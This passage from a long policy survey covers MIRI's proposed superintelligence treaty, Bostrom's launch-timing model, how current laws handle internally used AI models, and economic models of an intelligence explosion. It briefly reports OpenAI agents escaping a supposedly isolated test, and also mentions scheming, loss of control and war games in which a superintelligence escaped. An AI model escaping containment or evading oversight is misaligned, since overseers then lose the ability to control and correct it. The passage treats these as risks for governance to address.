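Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign an agreement to halt development. They expect leaders to become willing once they understand the danger, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals.

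Their main model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining it, and North Korea left and built its own. The world has survived those four failures, but by MIRI's reasoning it would not survive a single failure to stop a superintelligence.

A halt might also have to last for decades. If a treaty had a hypothetical 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 54% chance of lasting twenty years. Members could threaten a small country that broke the rules, but bombing American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war. The treaty would therefore last only as long as the United States and China both wanted it to. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, including switches that would let each country disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the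 basic draft.

Supporters can reply that a temporary halt is better than none. If the halt collapsed, companies would race with weaker models than if Plan A collapsed, because they would not have spent years improving them. They might also have fewer chips, because the council could have limited production.

### The power it would give governments

A government that tracks AI researchers and controls large computers could abuse those powers. Researchers, from graduate students to Nobel laureates, would need to know which ideas they could legally publish, and the technical body could change those limits at short notice. American courts have never settled whether a similar rule for privately developed nuclear secrets violates the right to free speech.

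Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give countries time to build institutions that could share that control. Scher and colleagues also propose narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries.

This is a reasonable reply to people who would let the race continue. It is less convincing against those who favour lighter rules, such as limits on research computing that a court or legislature could oversee. The draft treaty itself concentrates power, because the United States and China could amend it without any other member's consent. Other members could only make suggestions, and those that gave up their own AI projects would want more influence.

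### When better algorithms make cheating easier

Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a fixed ceiling on computing power would permit increasingly capable models, and hidden projects would need fewer chips each year.

The research ban is meant to slow this. Suppose, for illustration, that it cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.2-fold. The efficiency of training would then grow as follows:

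| Years into the halt | Without a research ban | With a mostly effective ban |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 10 | About 59,000-fold | 6-fold |
| 20 | About 3.5 billion-fold | 38-fold |

Progress would probably hit limits long before it reached the largest of these figures, but the table still shows why MIRI considers a research ban necessary. A ban would let regulators keep up by lowering the ceiling from time to time, while without one they would soon have to inspect computers in people's homes.

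But averages can hide sudden breakthroughs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. A few people with ordinary hardware might find the next such idea, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would be much weaker against a new kind of AI that needed few chips.

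### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%.

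People can also wait while researchers reduce the risk, though some will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk of extinction has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The rate at which safety work reduces the risk is r. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far. The same model gives these results for other waits:

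| Wait before launch | People alive today who survive the wait | Risk of extinction at launch | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 700 years |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 910 years |
| 20 years | 61% | 6% | About 810 years |
| 40 years | 37% | 0.7% | About 540 years |
| Never launch | n/a | n/a | 40 years |

On these assumptions, a halt of about a decade is better than launching immediately, but a forty-year halt is worse. Bostrom adds that old, sick and poor people generally have the most to gain from an early launch.

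In Bostrom's model, launching at once is the best choice even with a 95% risk of extinction that nobody could reduce, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life gives an expected 70 years, and people otherwise have only 40. Few people would accept that gamble. If Bostrom values each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is never to launch.

The calculation also leaves out everyone who might be born later. Extinction would prevent all those lives, whereas a delay would only postpone the benefits for them. Bostrom set future generations aside deliberately and notes in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall judgement would have to consider other factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

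Even when the model leaves out future generations, its results can be consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's case for halting development. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by only 1% a year, the model's optimal delay is 35 years. If safety research makes no progress, the optimal choice is never to launch. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be and how quickly researchers could make it safer. Better medical treatments would also strengthen the case for waiting, and MIRI's draft would allow researchers to use narrow AI to help develop them.

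Bostrom would rather reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers could learn most by studying the actual system. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because nobody can reliably tell when the next model will be dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, just running it could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom's pause would make good use of time if developers could contain the system while they studied it, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test, which is a reason to doubt that developers could.

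### What would be enough to resume

Most supporters of a halt do not want it to last forever. Bostrom reads Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting to build superintelligence eventually, perhaps with guidance from a team of people genetically engineered for extraordinary intelligence. Producing such a team would take decades.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a track record of several years of solving the problems they took on, and experts would have to agree that their methods worked. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the AI. The conditions might also include plans for mass unemployment or for preventing a few people from seizing power. Public support, which the Future of Life Institute requires, would be a further condition.

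None of these conditions has a numerical threshold or a deadline, and either the United States or China could veto lifting the ban. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become permanent in this way. The scientific condition is especially hard to meet because, by Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument, success with weaker systems doesn't prove that a method will work on a superintelligence.

A stricter test could require researchers to predict failures before they happen. Before training a new kind of model, independent teams would state what aims it was likely to acquire and how it would behave in situations unlike its training. Other researchers would then try to prove the predictions wrong. If the predictions held across several large increases in ability, experts would have some reason to trust a forecast about the next one. Such work would be possible under the draft, since the technical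 body could allow training runs above the ceiling for safety evaluations.

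## What governments have prepared

MIRI's treaty and Plan A both need governments that can see what AI companies are doing and order them to stop. Governments today can see some of what the companies are doing but have very little ability to stop them. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report on models they use only in-house, while the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements. Emergency plans are most advanced for cyberattacks.

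### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is very similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what these laws and the European rules require when a company uses a model internally.

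Under both state laws, a company must publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to outsiders. The duties for internal use are lighter. The company's published safety framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The company must review those assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, and must send the state a confidential summary of them every three months.

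California also requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. New York has no such rule, but it requires developers to register with the state, so officials know which companies the law covers.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers models used internally, because it mentions systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". The Act exempts systems built purely for scientific research, but they argue that this exemption shouldn't protect a company using AI to speed up its commercial development. The code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

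| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information on internal use | Confidential summary every three months | Confidential summary every three months | A high-level description of safety procedures |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report even if the company never releases the model |
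| Who decides that a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure | The company | The company | The company |

### What the reports leave out

Neither state law defines "extensively". A model may begin as an experiment, become a useful tool for a few researchers and end up running much of the laboratory, with no single day when its use became extensive. Kwon and Casper trace this problem to the rules for ordinary products, which are based on the assumption that a company finishes developing a product before using it.

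Internal models can also change faster than companies report on them. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains a little each day in February while connecting it to more tools. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it has no duty to disclose any of them before the next summary.

Those summaries don't include the test results behind them, and neither state can check whether the summaries are accurate. In Europe, companies must give regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities only when they put the model on the market. European officials can ask for more documents, but only if they know there is something to ask about. A model used only inside the company gets none of the complaints, reviews or independent tests that could alert them to a product on sale.

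Governments also lack the most useful number for detecting an intelligence explosion, which is the share of AI research done by AI. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. Anthropic chose to publish this figure for its own research, but no regulator could set a threshold of 50% and expect every company to report reaching it.

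Suppose a Californian company sent the state its summary, and the next day a new model doubled the pace of the company's research. State officials might not learn of this until three months later, from the company's own account in its next summary. The company would not have to file an incident report, because nothing had gone wrong, and it might already be using the model's successor by the time officials read that summary.

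The 10²⁶ threshold will also become less effective over time unless legislators lower it, because better algorithms reduce the number of calculations needed to reach a given capability. MIRI's ceiling on computing power would have the same problem. In two years, an equally capable model might need only about a ninth as many calculations.

### Who could order a stop

None of these laws requires a company to get a licence before training a model. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A company that reported everything on time would be free to continue.

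Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. It can also ask for measures to reduce a serious risk. But restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model only limits its availability on the European market, and wouldn't stop a company in San Francisco from using it for its own research.

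In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2026). The order explicitly states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing or "preclearance" for developing or releasing these models.

In an emergency, a president might turn to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump later rescinded that order. But Congress wrote the law mainly to make companies produce what the country needs for its defence. A president who used it to stop a company from training a model would probably be sued, and a judge might suspend the order during the case.

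In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. It would also ban companies from deploying an advanced system unless they take part in the department's evaluation programme.

Even this bill would barely restrict internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer that kept its best model in-house could break its duty to take part for years without triggering the ban on deployment. The department could still ask for the model's weights, but only if it knew the model existed.

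Exempting internal use would be strange, because the bill requires evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control. Both are more likely inside a company, where staff often use versions of a model without its usual safeguards and may let it change the company's code or start training runs. Extending the ban to internal use would fix the definition, but legislators would still have to specify when an experiment becomes use. One workable rule would be to count a model as in use if it can change the company's training code or start a training run on its own.

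Amodei's principles for a federal law include a power to block internal use, and the nonprofits suing the large developers have asked a judge for something broader, but neither is law. For now, an official convinced that a company was about to lose control of a model could call its chief executive, threaten to publicise the danger, or go to court with an untested argument.

### What Washington has arranged with the companies

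American agencies see some AI models before the public does. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which leads the testing, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

The June order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), added a second channel. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can hack. Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

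This is a sensible way to give hospitals and power companies a head start on patching their systems, but it has two weaknesses as a warning of an intelligence explosion. The scheme would miss a model that was outstanding at AI research but not exceptional at hacking. And because the 30 days are counted back from the first release to outsiders, a company could have been using the model to build its successor for months before the government saw it.

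Officials reviewed a draft of the scheme with developers at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only participating companies would know the details. Smaller laboratories objected to the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). There may be good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, but if the rest of the scheme stays secret too, outsiders cannot tell what result would make the government act, or whether it did act when a model produced that result.

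On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into systems;
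2. have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
3. have an independent outside auditor check it as well;
4. have a committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers training and provides for the outside check that both state laws lack. But it doesn't define what ability would be too dangerous to use, and the auditors report to the company's board. A board that received an alarming report could decide to carry on, and the government might never hear of it.

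The accord creates no legal duties, though its measures could be turned into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, the American government's new task force that Trump announced on 4 October, deals with AI in general. Its name does not show that it is planning for superintelligence, because on the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence".

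Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force with three other officials. Trump said it would coordinate the government's work so that the United States led the technology, which he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day that he hadn't said what powers the force would have. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies among the groups the force will consult.

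The White House AI task force's one firm deadline is for a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) relays a newspaper account that the task force has 120 days to deliver it. The task force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), so the report should arrive in February 2027.

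The force has also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that want the government's goodwill will probably comply, but the force can't fine a company that stays silent unless an existing law allows it. It also needs to know about more than incidents. A model that made research much faster without causing an incident would be at least as important as one that broke into another company's computers.

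The force could still use its February report to propose a measure of automated research that every large developer would report, and to name an official to receive the figures. Neither step would require the government to decide yet whether it should ever stop a company.

### Emergency plans and exercises

The government's most practical preparations are defenses against cyberattacks. The June order gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where officials, AI companies and infrastructure operators could find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. These measures would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

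A future president could cancel this order, just as Trump cancelled Biden's 2023 order. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service's guide to the new order, notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's.

Broader official strategies cover emergencies in less detail. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called for testing frontier models for national-security risks and adding AI to the government's playbooks for cyber incidents. In March 2026 Trump proposed a framework for national legislation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists topics for the framework, including child protection, free speech and the workforce, but does not list a sudden rise in AI's abilities.

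China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* the same month as the American plan. It called for countries to build systems for testing AI risks, share information about threats and develop emergency responses. This gives negotiators some common ground if a deal between the two countries ever becomes possible. But neither plan specifies a level of AI capability at which the government would act.

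Exercises can show what such plans are missing. The research organisation RAND runs a series called Infinite Potential, in which players act as the Principals Committee of America's National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Each scenario combines an immediate crisis with a sign that much more powerful AI is coming. Someone playing the national security advisor leads the discussion, and the group must recommend a response.

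RAND's Rich Girven reports that his team ran 52 of these sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. Each session lasted two hours, and together they took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 players per session. The players included policymakers, researchers and people from industry. RAND often repeats a scenario with different players. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) draws on four runs of the same crisis, so its conclusions don't depend on a single group.

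*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), one of the reports in the series, covers an emergency in which AI helps someone create a biological threat. It lists capabilities the government would need, including ways to track how dangerous AI abilities spread, better early warning of outbreaks, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence, and it offers playbooks for using them. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly, the players thought containing the AI capabilities was probably infeasible and preferred to build resilience, for instance through more medical countermeasures.

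Narayanan and Kapoor could take this as support for their view that governments should concentrate on resilience. It also supports the opposite view, because the players met after the capability had spread, when resilience was nearly the only option left. A government with the power to act earlier might have had more choices. Similarly, the players in Kokotajlo's war games usually agreed to shut AI down only after a superintelligence had escaped.

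A two-hour game can easily reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it can't show whether a real company would obey an order or whether a court would uphold it. A playbook from a research organisation doesn't give officials any new authority. A useful next exercise would have the companies' own lawyers and security staff try to carry out an order to pause one research job.

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, also took part in a full-day scenario exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes its findings as preliminary and recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, because these are becoming more plausible and might happen soon.

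### Acting on evidence as it arrives

The opening of the June order contains the American government's own case for waiting. The government credits the country's lead in AI to its industry's talent and to its own refusal to burden that industry with rules. It accepts that advanced AI raises new security problems and promises to keep working with companies on them "as these capabilities evolve". The best models also help defenders, so delaying them could leave hospitals and banks exposed for longer.

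Critics of voluntary arrangements tend to overlook how quickly they can be set up and revised. Trump signed the order on 2 June, and companies were reviewing a draft of the testing scheme nine weeks later. The accord, the task force and its charter all followed within about two and a half weeks of one another. Legislatures rarely work that fast, and officials can revise a voluntary scheme as soon as they learn that it measures the wrong thing.

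Legislation takes years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California took almost two years to get from its first frontier-AI bill, which the governor vetoed, to a law in force. If Congress started today and took as long as the EU, its law wouldn't apply until 2031. Chan and colleagues cite extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

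The government's approach therefore works only while companies cooperate. They may do so through years of gradual progress, when a company would rather accept a few weeks' delay than damage its relationship with Washington. A company is least likely to cooperate when it believes its next model will put it permanently ahead, and officials would then need a legal power that Congress has not yet given them.

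Congress could pass a narrow law now, while it waits for more evidence. The law could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, and let a named official pause a specific research job for, say, 30 days if the reported figures crossed a set level. A court could review each pause, and the power could lapse after two years unless Congress renewed it. Someone who expects slow progress would lose little, because the pause would probably never be used. The hard part would be agreeing on the level, which depends on how sharply capabilities could rise once AI does most of the research.

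## How fast capabilities could rise

Choosing a sensible level at which to pause research requires some idea of what would happen if it continued. Once AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, progress might become ten times as fast within two years, or it might slow down as the easy improvements run out and companies lack the chips to test new ideas. Economists have a simple model for predicting which will happen, but its prediction depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

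### The takeoff debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea of runaway AI self-improvement, debated it with the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, so one project could go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that ability comes from many small innovations made by many people and firms, so one project was unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else.

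Hanson still expected enormous change. In an article the same year, he pointed out that economic growth had jumped when people took up farming and again when they built factories. He calculated that after a third jump of similar size, the world economy would double every week to every month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether the change would happen inside one project or across the whole economy than about how fast it would be.

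In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed in terms of world output, which can be measured with ordinary economic statistics. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19% a year for four years, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

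Economic statistics could miss the early stages of a takeoff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could improve very quickly at optimising code while remaining mediocre at most other jobs, in which case world output would look normal during a takeoff inside the laboratories.

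They also distinguish automation from acceleration, which Good had conflated. Progress could slow even if AI did all the research, because good ideas might become harder to find at a faster rate than AI improved at finding them.

### How the loop works

Chan and colleagues focus on software because its feedback loop is the fastest. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. In an early example from 2025, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

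One percent matters little by itself, but the workforce making such discoveries could become very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

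To work out what such a workforce would do to the pace of progress, Chan and colleagues use a model that economists developed for innovation in general. Let A be the quality of AI software and L the amount of research labour. With ^ meaning "to the power of", and leaving out a constant:

speed at which A rises = A^(1 − β) × L^λ

Lambda (λ) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so a higher β means past success slows later progress more.

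While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation it grows along with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of L gives:

percentage growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, because the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down. AI still helps to build better AI, but each round contributes less to the pace than the one before. Researchers usually express this comparison as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, called the returns to research effort, and growth speeds up only when r is above 1.

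In their worked example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress now takes to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = about 17 months

By that time progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth takes about five weeks. Lowering λ and keeping everything else the same gives very different results:

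| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace at the end compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | 3 years and 4 months | The same |
| 0.81 | 0.80 | 115% | Just over 6 years | About three-tenths |

Even in the first row, the total gain over those 17 months is modest. Nine doublings make software about 500 times as efficient, which developers would reach in 3 years and 4 months at today's pace. In the model, the doublings then keep getting shorter, and A becomes infinite at about 19 months. Nobody expects this to happen, but it is unclear how far real progress would follow the curve before something stopped it.

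The example also relies on an unusually high value of λ. More researchers usually means more duplicated work, so λ should be no higher than 1, as Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. With λ at 1 and r still at 1.39, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

### How well anyone knows r

The two values in the example are averages from three fields of AI. Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied these fields in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They compared the number of papers published in each field with estimates of how quickly its software had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, all on the explosive side.

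The estimates are much more uncertain than that range suggests. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both extend below 1, one of them to 0.38.

Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research. Language models depend on a technique called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves out that work. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth since ChatGPT's release. Each year, the company's spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models had improved threefold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, these figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

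Historical estimates may also overstate what software research can achieve on its own. Companies were using more compute every year while they made their software discoveries, and some of those discoveries help only in very large models. The transformer, for example, helps a great deal at high levels of compute but rather little at low ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the same research effort might achieve less than the estimates imply, and the true r would be lower.

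Other omissions could instead make the estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which account for much recent progress. They also count AI researchers without allowing for their ability, so r could be higher than estimated if AI researchers become more able as well as more numerous. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely hold a conversation, would achieve little. Chan and colleagues similarly say that one genius may be worth more than a huge number of mediocre researchers.

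The model may fail at this scale. Economists designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. In a software explosion, that number could grow a hundredfold in a year or so. Taken literally, the model implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, but in practice they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

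### Compute

Experiments need chips, and a software explosion by definition happens with roughly the chips a company already has. It therefore depends on whether extra thought can replace extra experiments. A clever researcher may choose better experiments, or learn from small ones what others would need large ones to discover. But someone eventually has to test whether an idea works in a full-sized model.

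*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company swaps one input for the other when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, cognitive labor can largely replace compute, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits progress.

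Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers' labor at 2.58. Computing had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies had bought so much more of it that they seemed to treat the two as interchangeable. For their second estimate, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models had grown so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. This estimate was about zero, meaning that more thinking adds nothing without more experiments.

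So the same data suggest that an explosion is plausible or nearly impossible, depending on how large experiments have to be. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that their second result could be badly wrong if that ratio changed much over time.

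Ho and Whitfill considered a case between these extremes, in which labour can partly replace compute but with diminishing benefit. Their adjustment for this divides every estimate of r by three, which puts them all below 1. In the worked example, r would fall from 1.39 to 0.46 and nine doublings would take more than 23 years.

Software progress might still be rapid for a time even if compute is a real bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows that under one common assumption, an elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor of about 0.83, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold before a shortage of compute prevented further acceleration. A year's progress would then take about 12 days. Any elasticity below 1 limits the speedup, but the transition would be slow only if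 the elasticity were close to zero.

Companies can also buy more chips. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more compute, which makes better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this economic loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop couldn't. It would be slower because it depends on factories, power stations and planning permission. Local opposition in America led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

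### Data and tasks that resist automation

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have responded by letting models learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. This method suits AI research, where an agent can change some code, run it and see within minutes whether it is faster. It is much less suited to biology, because researchers have to wait for cell cultures to grow. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to stop the loop of AI improving AI.

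Tasks that only people can do would limit how much AI could speed up research. If people still did a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could become at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. This limit would rise if each new model could take over more of the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better technology, which makes AI researchers cheaper to run and also reduces the share of tasks that need a person. If each doubling of the technology halved that share, two doublings would raise the limit in the example from 10 to 20 to 40 times the old speed. If AI only became cheaper, the limit would stay at 10 however many copies a company ran.

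Some accelerations would be brief because AI can improve only part of the work. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can't improve, then training would become only twice as efficient even if AI made the other half free. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress is rapid until a neglected part of the work becomes the obstacle. Such a spurt could look the same as the start of an intelligence explosion.

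### The time each generation takes

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the worked example, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days and the twentieth takes less than a day, so a company couldn't train a new model from scratch for each of these doublings.

Ord's analysis centres on this delay, which he calls generation time, the time it takes to get from one improved system to the next. The usual equations leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord proved that once a model includes it, capability can approach infinity in a finite time only if generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, this cannot happen, however large the improvement per generation.

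*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation of models need not shorten the time it takes to develop the next. The survey also notes that checking each new system may become more expensive.

Ord thinks the most likely intelligence explosion would have three stages. Growth would accelerate as AI replaced people and shortened the time needed to develop each generation. Once that time could get no shorter, growth would continue at a steady but very high rate, then level off as it approached some limit. Even the steady rate could be alarming. If each generation took three months and improved software tenfold, software would improve 10,000-fold in a year.

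Companies may also find ways to avoid long training runs. They can improve an existing model several times without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either approach can go. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, because a falling figure would be one of the few direct signs that the feedback loop of AI improving AI was speeding up.

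### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

These models mostly describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI already contributes enough for progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those points have to roughly double effective research, so each point has to add about 15%.

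Anthropic's recent models give a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was uncertain. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, well short of 15%, which would have made them about nine times as productive.

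This is the most useful calculation of its kind so far, but its conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and they also cite an estimate of ten times. Using the higher figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which Anthropic would already have passed. But they think the fourfold gain in staff output is very likely an overestimate. If AI had only doubled output, each point would have added about 4%, which is below the threshold under either assumption. They add that the benefit per point has probably been rising, so an average over the whole period could understate the benefit from the latest models.

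### What the companies' figures show

Measurements from inside the AI companies show that AI does a growing share of the work and that progress has sped up. None of them measures r, because r describes what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of compute, and every company has been adding compute and staff throughout.

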